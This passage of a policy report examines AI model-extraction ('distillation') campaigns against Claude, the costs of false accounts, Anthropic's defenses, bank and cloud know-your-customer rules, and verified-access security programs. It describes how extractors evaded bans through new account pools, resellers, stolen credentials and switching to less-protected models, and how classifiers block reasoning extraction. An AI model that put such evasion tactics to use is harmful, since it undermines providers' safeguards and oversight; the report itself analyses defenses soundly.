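In the February case, the extractors ran 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 667 per account. Suppose each identity cost $30. The extractors would then have paid $720,000, or 4.5 cents per exchange. If Anthropic had caught each account after 50 exchanges, the extractors would have needed 320,000 identities to get the same data, which would have cost $9.6 million, or 60 cents per exchange.

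DeepSeek publicly put its training cost at $5.6 million, which the US agencies call misleadingly low because it leaves out the cost of the data. A bill of $720,000 is about an eighth of that amount, and $9.6 million is about 1.7 times it.

The next table adds two more assumed account prices. An account might cost $1 if it requires only an email address and a phone number. At $400 per account, slow detection would cost the extractors as much as fast detection does at $30.

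| Price of one account | Banned after 667 exchanges | Banned after 50 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.15 cents ($24,000 in all) | 2 cents ($320,000) |
| $30 | 4.5 cents ($720,000) | 60 cents ($9.6 million) |
| $400 | 60 cents ($9.6 million) | $8 ($128 million) |

Catching accounts about 13 times sooner has the same effect as making identities 13 times more expensive. A company can improve its detection, but it has little control over the price of a false identity. Detection alone achieves little when accounts are nearly free, since extractors who pay $1 per account still pay only 2 cents per exchange. An identity check is worth most to a company that already detects extraction quickly.

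According to 许, Anthropic banned some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. At a steady pace, an account that lasted two hours would make about 70 exchanges, and a $30 identity would add a little over 40 cents to the cost of each one.

The price of an account may be far below $30, though. Moonshot's network of 5,380 accounts carried almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, only about 56 per account. At $30 each, the accounts would have cost about $161,000, or 54 cents per request, which seems a lot to pay to answer customers' questions. Either the accounts were much cheaper or they also carried other traffic. Resellers also use credentials stolen from legitimate customers. An extractor who uses these needs no new identity, because the real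 customer has already passed any check the provider requires.

Faster detection also raises the risk that a company will mistake researchers for copiers, because it has little evidence after 50 exchanges. Fifty questions from a standard mathematics test look much the same whether the sender is evaluating Claude or copying it. After 5,000 exchanges, the company might see that the sender had worked through a published test set once and stopped.

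### Whether identity checks deter rival laboratories

Extraction continued after the checks began. Anthropic tightened verification for three kinds of account by February and introduced photo-ID checks in April. It later attributed about as many false accounts to Alibaba alone as it had to three companies combined in February, and many more exchanges. According to the US agencies, Z.ai extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. OpenAI had already been checking API customers for over a year when this extraction took place.

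This is still weak evidence that the checks failed. Both companies check only some of their users. The agencies describe extraction through cloud providers and shared subscriptions as well as the companies' own APIs, but OpenAI's organization check covers only API customers. Anthropic was also looking harder for extraction by the summer and may have found a larger share of it. Demand probably rose too, since each new Claude model gave rivals something new to copy, and nobody knows how much extraction there would have been without the checks.

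Anthropic's September disclosure also describes a narrower purpose for its identity checks, much as Shihipar does. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, the company can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Because this check follows detection, it can't catch an extractor the systems haven't noticed. A scientist working from one of those countries can also face the same check as a reseller.

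Lawfare reports that intermediaries in the resale market still get accounts past identity checks, in some cases with real people as the account holders. If the checks had made accounts scarce, resale prices should have risen. The prices ChinaTalk found suggest that accounts were still cheap, although resellers can also offer discounts by using stolen payment cards or secretly substituting a weaker model. Better evidence would be a series of resale prices from before and after April 2026, or figures from Anthropic on how long false accounts survive and how many flagged users pass the check.

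The accused companies adapted to bans and safeguards. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its employees then continued the project with Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, which they considered less well protected.

Anthropic saw no extraction attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. This is the best sign that restricting access can keep rivals out. However, Anthropic got this result by excluding nearly everyone, including most researchers, so it is little evidence of how well photo-ID checks would protect a model that anyone can buy.

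The largest measured drop in extraction came from changes to the models and the API. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the data extractors collected by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that extractors were getting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic used three layers of defense, none of which requires users to show identification. It restricted access to Claude's reasoning, added classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and made repeated attempts more expensive through tighter usage limits and charges for blocked requests.

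That result comes from Anthropic's own measurements, which can't include extraction it failed to detect. The result also covers only reasoning, and a rival can still train on Claude's final answers. Zhipu's behavior suggests that some of the extraction may have moved to other companies' models.

The new defenses also affect honest users, though less severely than losing an account would. Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%, so a researcher who sends 50,000 ordinary requests should have fewer than 50 blocked. The rate is probably higher for researchers who study Claude's reasoning, because their requests resemble what the classifiers look for. Since September 24, customers have also had to pay for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake, if the safeguard that blocked them meets the 0.1% standard.

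A second restriction applies to API accounts opened after August 31. On the newest models, their users can't edit the part of a conversation that led to Claude's reasoning. Extractors use such edits, but a safety researcher might also change one sentence of a conversation to see whether Claude reasons differently. The restriction prevents a new doctoral student with a new account from running this test, which a laboratory with an older account can still run.

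### Replies from China and the commercial objection

China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry. Tian pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder", meaning to stop others from advancing as it had. Tian was not a neutral observer, and three months later Anthropic accused SenseTime of extraction too.

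Tian is right that distillation is common. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that treats extraction as one way China could catch up with US AI, notes that OpenAI sells tools for distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points to prominent early research on reasoning that built on Google's Gemini. But Anthropic objects to fraud, use from China, and copying without permission, not to distillation itself. Tian's argument doesn't answer the charge that the accounts were false.

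Many Western critics found Anthropic's complaint hypocritical. Lichtenberg reports that commenters cited the $1.5 billion Anthropic had agreed to pay authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, and a separate dispute over taking content from Reddit. Anthropic's past conduct doesn't make its accusations false, but it weakens the company's claim to be defending a principle about other people's work and makes a commercial motive easier to believe.

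Anthropic gives two public reasons for its defenses. One is that copied models lack the original's safeguards. The company reports from its own experiments that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the exchanges used to train it contain little on those subjects. The other is that extraction undermines US limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic supports. Even if both reasons are sound, the defenses also help Anthropic's business, because a rival that can't copy Claude has to spend more to compete with it.

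According to 许, the company also tried to stop extraction by turning away paying traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, and called the lost revenue meaningful. This is some evidence of sincerity, but a company protecting a commercial lead would do the same if it expected to lose more to the copies.

How much inconvenience researchers should accept depends partly on the reason for stopping extraction. If extraction mainly spreads dangerous abilities, stopping it benefits the public, and a wrongly rejected scientist bears part of the burden of providing that benefit. If it mainly cuts into Anthropic's revenue, that scientist loses access to protect a company's profits, and Anthropic has a stronger obligation to pay for fast appeals and human review.

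## Customer identification in banking and cloud computing

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and researchers have tested whether the rules work. Most of the results are discouraging, but some countries have made them work. AI companies could also borrow some of the banks' remedies for customers who are wrongly rejected.

### What banks must do

A US bank must identify each customer and find out who ultimately owns any company that opens an account (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). It must also assess how risky each customer is and investigate the riskier ones more closely, which is called enhanced due diligence. It must then monitor what customers do and report suspicious activity to the government. Most countries have similar rules because the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental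 body the G7 set up in 1989, writes international standards and publishes lists of countries that fall short.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each adopted parts of this system.

| Duty of a US bank | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Photo ID from API organizations that want certain models | Photo ID from selected users and from organizations |
| Find out who owns a company | Official business documents for some products | Registration number; ban on Chinese-owned companies |
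| Look harder at riskier customers | Separate review for some models and programs | ID checks on accounts that show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country |
| Monitor activity | Yes, including for signs of hacking | Yes, including for signs of extraction |

Banks must report suspicious activity to the government, whereas Anthropic published its findings on extraction and wrote to senators about Alibaba.

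Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reports rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive. Because banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, people split large sums across accounts or days, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. The extractors who spread their requests to Claude over thousands of false accounts used much the same method.

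### The shell-company experiment

The best test of customer identification comes from the trade in shell companies, which do no real business. Most have legal uses, but a criminal can use one to hold money or property without appearing as the owner. Corporate service providers sell them, often for a few hundred dollars, and are supposed to collect proof of the buyer's identity under FATF's standards.

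Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this in *Global Shell Games* by posing as 21 invented consultants. They emailed 7,466 inquiries to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. Each provider received a randomly chosen version. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the international rules, warned of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

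Of the providers' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, which the researchers defined as a certified copy of a government photo ID. That includes 22% that asked for no identity document at all. The other 52% asked for a certified copy or refused the business.

Shell company providers in rich countries were the least likely to ask buyers for ID. On average, a buyer had to approach more than 25 providers in tax havens before one offered a company without any ID, compared with about 12 in developing countries and 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the US sample, 41.5% of the providers that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a peer-reviewed article, confirmed that firms in OECD countries complied least.

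Enforcement probably explains much of the gap. The United States did not license these providers, while providers in several countries that regulated them almost always asked for documents. An identification rule can therefore work if somebody supervises the firms that apply it.

The next table shows how providers in the international sample responded to five versions of the email. The first four columns are shares of all inquiries and leave out replies that asked for weaker ID. The last column is calculated from the same counts.

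| Version of the email | No reply | Refusal | Offer with no ID | Request for certified ID | Certified ID, share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 44.9% | 11.1% | 8.7% | 18.9% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% | 37% |
| Warning of penalties | 49.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 32% |
| Offer of extra money | 49.9% | 12.3% | 6.0% | 14.2% | 28% |

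Providers that replied to a suspicious customer were about as likely to ask for certified ID as those that replied to a Norwegian customer. FATF's rules, however, require firms to adjust their checks to the risk.

Some providers screened customers by not replying. Most of the silent firms in the US sample also ignored a harmless follow-up question from the researchers, so silence usually had nothing to do with risk. But because the emails were assigned at random, the extra 13 percentage points of non-response to the terrorism email must have come from its content. This screening would also have turned away an honest Lebanese consultant to a charity, and a terrorist would have avoided it by claiming to be Norwegian.

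The researchers emphasize that offering extra money reduced requests for certified ID, but it also reduced offers that required no ID. It seems to have made some providers less strict and others more wary. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) found in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that mentioning international law had no significant effect overall, although Allred and colleagues found that firms in tax havens did respond to it. All these results concern offers made by email, and some providers might still have asked for a passport before completing a sale.

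A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers of service without ID rose from 8.7% to 10% of inquiries, while requests for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of providers, so the decline may not be real. In a separate test, the researchers asked banks for corporate accounts and found that they also paid little attention to risk.

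OpenAI and Anthropic have a stronger motive to check customers' identities than a seller of shell companies does, because extraction and misuse hurt their own businesses. Unofficial resellers of Claude are more like the shell-company providers in the experiment, since they lose a sale whenever they turn a customer away.

### How much crime the rules stop

*Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) gives the most quoted estimate of how much anti-money laundering rules affect criminal finances, which is less than 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind it. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money each year, and banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

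Nobody can observe the $3 trillion, and Pol's abstract describes the data as poorly validated. But even large errors would not change the basic result. If criminals made only $1 trillion and authorities recovered $9 billion, the share recovered would still be 0.9%.

The more serious problem is that money recovered is a narrow measure of success. It leaves out crimes that people abandoned because they couldn't hide the proceeds, and the higher fees that launderers charge when their work becomes harder.

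Other researchers have found little sign of these wider effects. Nazzari and Reuter reviewed the research and found no evidence that the laws had deterred laundering, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). They partly blame the United States and other wealthy countries, which pushed poorer ones to adopt the rules but failed to carry out critical parts themselves. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) call the system expensive and apparently far from effective, though they acknowledge that its effects are hard to measure. Findley and colleagues quote David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, as saying in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate" because banks treated them as a box-ticking exercise.

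Defenders of the rules reply that records help investigators after a crime. In December 2009, officials in Bangkok searched a plane leased by a New Zealand shell company and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. There was no information on who controlled the company. If the firm that set it up had kept a copy of the owner's passport, investigators would have had a name to start from. Pol's $3 billion figure counts only recovered money, so it leaves out convictions in which the authorities recovered none.

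This is a good argument for keeping records, but its supporters would need to show how often the records help solve cases and whether cheaper records would work as well. It also fits AI companies better than an argument based on prevention, because Wybitul expects ordinary ID checks to help mainly with tracing.

### Customers without the right papers

About 1.3 billion adults have no account with a bank or mobile-money service, according to the World Bank's 2025 slides on its Global Findex survey. Most are too poor to see much use for one. *The Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which gives the full results, reports that many also lacked the necessary documents. Respondents could give more than one reason.

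| Region | Adults without an account who cite missing documents |
|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | 31% |
| India | 31% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 20% |
| South Asia, except India | 20% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 11% |

When the survey asked people in Sub-Saharan Africa why they had no mobile-money account, between 22% and 33% cited documents as a reason, depending on the subregion. Another chapter of the same report gives a regional figure of 15%, so the size of the problem there is uncertain.

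Many adults without accounts have an ID. Klapper and colleagues found that 95% of adults in low- and middle-income countries have one, as do two thirds of adults without accounts in Sub-Saharan Africa. Some people without accounts probably lack another document, such as a utility bill in their own name to prove their address.

One missing document can also block access to several services. In much of Sub-Saharan Africa, people need an ID to register a SIM card and a registered SIM card to open a mobile-money account. In Uganda, 79% of adults without an ID said they had trouble getting a SIM card, and about half had trouble using financial services. A researcher without an ID might be unable to pay for an AI account even before the provider asks for a selfie to verify their identity.

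Banks also turn away people with valid identity documents. In a practice known as de-risking, some banks drop whole countries or sectors, such as charities that work in war zones. Suppose a bank earns $200 a year from a small charity's account and a proper risk assessment costs $500. The bank loses money on the charity even if the assessment finds nothing wrong, and it risks a fine if it skips the assessment. Refusing all such charities is the cheapest option. The Findex survey can't show how common this is, because it didn't include refusal by a bank among the reasons respondents could choose.

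An AI company faces a similar calculation when it decides whether to assess customers in a difficult country or exclude them all. A few academic accounts bring in little revenue, so the company has little commercial reason to pay for careful review.

### Simplified checks for low-risk customers

In February 2025, FATF (2025) changed its standards in response to this kind of exclusion. Countries must now allow and encourage simplified checks where the risk is lower. Regulators must also watch for overcompliance, meaning stricter checks than the risk justifies. Firms that have taken suitable precautions no longer need to treat a customer they have never met in person as a potentially higher risk.

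A simplified check might accept a weaker identity document for an account that can hold only a small balance. FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, has said that most people without access to financial services pose no higher risk and are excluded because of cost or missing documents.

Guidance that FATF published a few months later describes what some countries already do:

- Swedish banks can confirm an asylum seeker's identity online with the national migration agency.
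- The Dutch banking association sets out how to treat low-, neutral- and high-risk customers connected with countries on the EU's high-risk list, so that a bank need not treat them all alike.
- Singapore's retail banks offer limited accounts to higher-risk people, such as those convicted of serious financial crimes, and monitor them more closely. Banks there must document their risk assessments and provide a clear review process when they reject a customer or close an account.

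The Swedish method would help an asylum seeker whose paper certificate OpenAI and Anthropic would probably refuse. For researchers, a university could do what the migration agency does, by confirming that a doctoral student works there. Singapore's limited accounts suggest a way to treat safety testers whose requests look suspicious. The AI company could keep the account open, restrict the most dangerous capabilities and monitor the use of the rest. OpenAI already does something similar by letting rejected customers keep their existing access, but it does not promise them a review.

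### Customer checks for cloud computing

Egan and Heim proposed applying know-your-customer (KYC) requirements to the companies that rent out the chips used to train AI models. US export rules restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips over the internet. Under the proposal, a provider would identify any customer that rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. The provider would collect incorporation papers, the names of directors and owners, the owners' home addresses and ID numbers, and a general statement of purpose. It would also report high-risk customers to the government.

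The threshold would keep most researchers out of the scheme. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the amount of computation used to train models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. As an illustration, suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ calculations and one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. Reaching the threshold then takes

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours.

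A university laboratory that rented eight chips around the clock would need about 99 years. OpenAI's organization check has no comparable allowance for small users, so a student who sends ten requests to a restricted model faces the same check as a company that sends ten million.

Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so they could apply the threshold without looking at a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. But a provider can't easily confirm what the chips are doing, and some cloud services are designed to prevent the provider from seeing a customer's work. A customer could also split a project among several providers to stay under the threshold, as some bank customers do with deposits. Providers could catch this by comparing records, though US competition law may limit what they can share.

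The threshold would need regular revision. Egan and Heim wrote that the computation used for training was doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, it would increase by a factor of 8 to 64 in three years, which would bring many more customers into the scheme. But more efficient training methods could let dangerous models fall below the threshold. The scheme would also miss small specialized models, including some that already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues later argued that compute providers should have legal obligations connected with AI development.

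The US government proposed a different version on January 29, 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the obligations would have extended to foreign resellers. Providers would also have had to report when they knew that a foreign customer's business could result in a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*.

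The identification requirement did not depend on how much computing a customer rented, so a Kenyan doctoral student renting one machine would have faced a check that Egan and Heim's threshold would have spared them. US customers might have faced questions too, since a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking. The i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. That would have been cheaper, but a customer with something to hide could have lied.

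As far as the public record shows, the rule had not been finalized or taken effect by late 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an AI policy database, lists it as proposed but not finalized, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal rested on a 2021 order from President Trump and a 2023 order from President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a separate draft rule that would have restricted exports of AI chips worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

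### Where the comparison with banking fails

Banks and AI companies both face customers who use false names or split their activity among accounts, and both can find it cheaper to refuse a whole group than to assess each member.

Unlike an AI company, a bank can see the transaction it is supposed to stop. In money laundering, moving the money is the offense, and the bank knows the amount, the sender and the recipient. An AI company sees the user's question and the model's answer, but the harm happens later and elsewhere, in a rival's training run or a criminal's laboratory.

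A bank can also freeze money before it leaves an account, and a court may be able to recover it afterward. Nobody can take back an answer that a model has given, so when Anthropic closes a false account, the extractor keeps the answers it has already collected.

Cloud computing is closer to banking in this respect. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a provider can cut off a customer's computing power at any stage. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so a provider that discovers a false name halfway through can still stop the customer from finishing the model.

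A bank can open a limited account and monitor it, because it may still be able to stop a bad payment later. An AI company can safely do the same only for capabilities whose misuse it can tolerate until it catches the user. Where a few answers could do serious harm, an AI company therefore has a better reason than a bank to check customers before serving them, which also makes delays harder to avoid for researchers who want those answers.

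## Verified access for security and biology work

Anthropic and OpenAI block many requests about hacking and biology on their strongest public models, because a few answers could do serious harm. People who need the answers for their work can apply to a verified access program, which relaxes a model's safeguards or opens a restricted model for applicants who pass a check. For security work, both companies give independent researchers the lowest level of access and reserve the higher levels for organizations. OpenAI also reserves its biology programs for organizations.

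### Why the models block legitimate work

Defenders and attackers want many of the same things from a model. A tester who suspects a flaw in a hospital's software may have to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to show that it is real, and a thief would ask for the same program. Filters in OpenAI's ordinary models block most cybersecurity prompts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). OpenAI describes the limits more mildly and recommends those models for reviewing and repairing code. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for applicants, Claude's ordinary users can also review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts. They may be blocked when they check whether an exploit works or carry out a penetration test, an attack on a computer system with its owner's permission.

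Biologists faced tighter restrictions. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Classifiers, small AI systems that screen requests and answers, sent these questions to the weaker Claude Opus 5. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Legitimate work can also look dangerous. For example, the scientists who developed the blood pressure drug captopril started from toxic parts of snake venom.

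In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Scientists probably send a large share of the requests that are still diverted, because the retraining mainly stopped the classifier from diverting questions about health and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

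Under a verified access program, safeguards block fewer requests from approved accounts. Approval usually covers one subject, so a member of Anthropic's security program who asks about a biological virus gets the same treatment as anybody else. Some security requests also remain blocked, even for members. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Misalignment means that the model acts against its developer's or user's intentions, which verifying the user's identity does not prevent.

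### Project Glasswing

Anthropic at first chose who could use its strongest hacking model. On April 7, 2026, it announced that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company did not plan to release the model generally, but hoped to offer similarly capable models widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got access, as did more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits.

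In June, Anthropic added 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that no AI developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

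A security team's success used to depend mostly on its talent, data and infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that it now also depends on access to models, which gives AI companies power over which defenders get the best tools. The same is true of researchers. In spring 2026, a university group that looks for flaws in web browsers was competing with companies that had Mythos Preview.

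The organizations chosen as Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of the flaws were rated critical or high severity. Anthropic believes the real impact is at least five times larger, because the figures come from a survey of only some partners.

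### The three levels of Anthropic's security program

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older program that had relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. The new Cyber Verification Program has three levels, all of which include Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
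| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
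| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Applicants only have to attest to the security controls. The controls make accounts harder to hijack, which an identity check alone doesn't do. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and no longer allow long-lived API keys.

Anthropic stores program members' data by default so that it can look for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can avoid this for internal work. Other members' stored data may include security flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The storage rule also excludes most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of the requests that Anthropic's safeguards flag. A laboratory whose university buys Claude through Bedrock would need another account to join.

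Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, but it doesn't explain what the government checks or whether the government can veto an applicant. New applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and list the work they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify. Anthropic is moving all Glasswing members to Specialized Access, so a bank it picked for Glasswing in the spring will have more access than a similar bank that applies now, unless the new applicant can show a special need.

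Some activities stay banned at every level, including destroying data or devices on a large scale, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. The ban also covers any request with a stated malicious intent.

A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence. An organization that applies for a higher level but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower one while Anthropic finishes its review. These terms are more generous than OpenAI's terms for photo-ID checks.

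### Where three applicants stop

An independent researcher might look for flaws in open-source software and live on bug bounties, the payments companies make for reported flaws. This researcher needs a paid Claude plan, a photo ID and a phone in case a selfie is required, and must also describe the work. Anthropic counts independent bug bounty research as internal use, so the researcher doesn't need the separate approval that firms need to work for clients. Claims Journal describes Defense Access as open to researchers with a record of reported flaws. Anthropic's help page doesn't list such a record as a requirement, so a beginner may also have a chance.

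The researcher can't go beyond Defense Access, because Anthropic doesn't accept individuals at the higher levels, however skilled they are. Claude may therefore confirm a suspected flaw but refuse to help develop a full exploit for it. A researcher who works through a registered company might get higher access. A security firm can support an application for Red Team Access with a recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws, as long as the credit is in the firm's name. Two people with equally good records could get different access because only one of them signed reports with a company name.

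An independent tester who studies Claude itself would gain less from the program. To find out whether Claude helps attackers, the tester has to use the version that attackers can get, but an approved account has weaker safeguards. The ban on stated malicious intent also covers many standard safety-test questions, which state a harmful purpose to test whether the model refuses.

The second applicant is a university laboratory with a professor and ten doctoral students who share an API account. An administrator of the account has to apply on the university's behalf, and getting permission to do so may take longer than Anthropic's two-day review. After that, the laboratory has a good chance of getting Defense Access.

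For Red Team Access, Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from in-house red teams (an organization's own testers), security firms, smaller testing firms and government red teams. A university laboratory that invents new attack methods fits none of these categories. It could apply as an in-house red team, but then it would need proof of the university's security program, such as a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 or a paid bug bounty program that has run for a year. The university's IT department may have a certificate, but the department protects the campus network and probably has nothing to do with the laboratory's research. Students who work on their own laptops would also fail the requirement to use devices the organization controls.

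A department that shared one API account could also exceed the 75-user limit, because every administrator of the account counts toward it. If the total goes over, everyone loses access until it falls back within the limit.

The third applicant is a testing firm with three employees, founded eight months ago. It has no CVE credit, no testing accreditation and no membership in a recognized security body. Anthropic asks a firm without any of these for a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. The firm is therefore limited to Defense Access for another four months, even if each of its testers has twenty years of experience.

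Once the firm has Red Team Access, it can still test only its own systems. To test a client's systems, it needs a separate approval, which it can't apply for until it has the first. Anthropic aims to process that second application in about a week. Clients may receive finished reports that the firm's staff have reviewed, but they can't send requests to Claude or see its raw answers. Even if Anthropic meets its targets, the firm would wait three weeks to use Claude for client work at this level, while a large company's own red team could start after two.

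### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. At the same time, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The program is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products, and since August it has had two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

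Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers much the same defensive work as Anthropic's Defense Access. Daybreak Red adds advanced security tests and specialized hacking models. OpenAI accepts only organizations for Daybreak Red, with exceptions for a few individuals. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialized model, requires an additional approval.

The model an individual can use with relaxed safeguards is weaker at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organization has Daybreak Red. Anthropic relaxes safeguards on its newest Mythos model even for individuals with Defense Access, though less than it does for red teams.

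OpenAI also requires individuals to pass a government ID check and further identity checks through Persona, and it considers signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since October 1, 2026, individuals have also needed a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. A researcher who turns off the required security settings can lose access and has to verify again. OpenAI doesn't offer the program in every region, so a security researcher may be able to use ChatGPT but not Daybreak.

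A testing firm would find OpenAI's rules on client work harder to interpret than Anthropic's. OpenAI lets members test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but it bars the use of Daybreak in "customer-facing workflows". TechRadar reports that a separate partner program lets security companies use the models in work for clients. A small firm should probably ask OpenAI which program it needs before it signs a contract.

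OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that thousands of people at 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September 3. Glasswing had about 200 participants after its June expansion, and Anthropic's help page gives no total for the program that replaced it. The companies' program pages also don't list how many applicants were rejected, so outsiders can't calculate approval rates.

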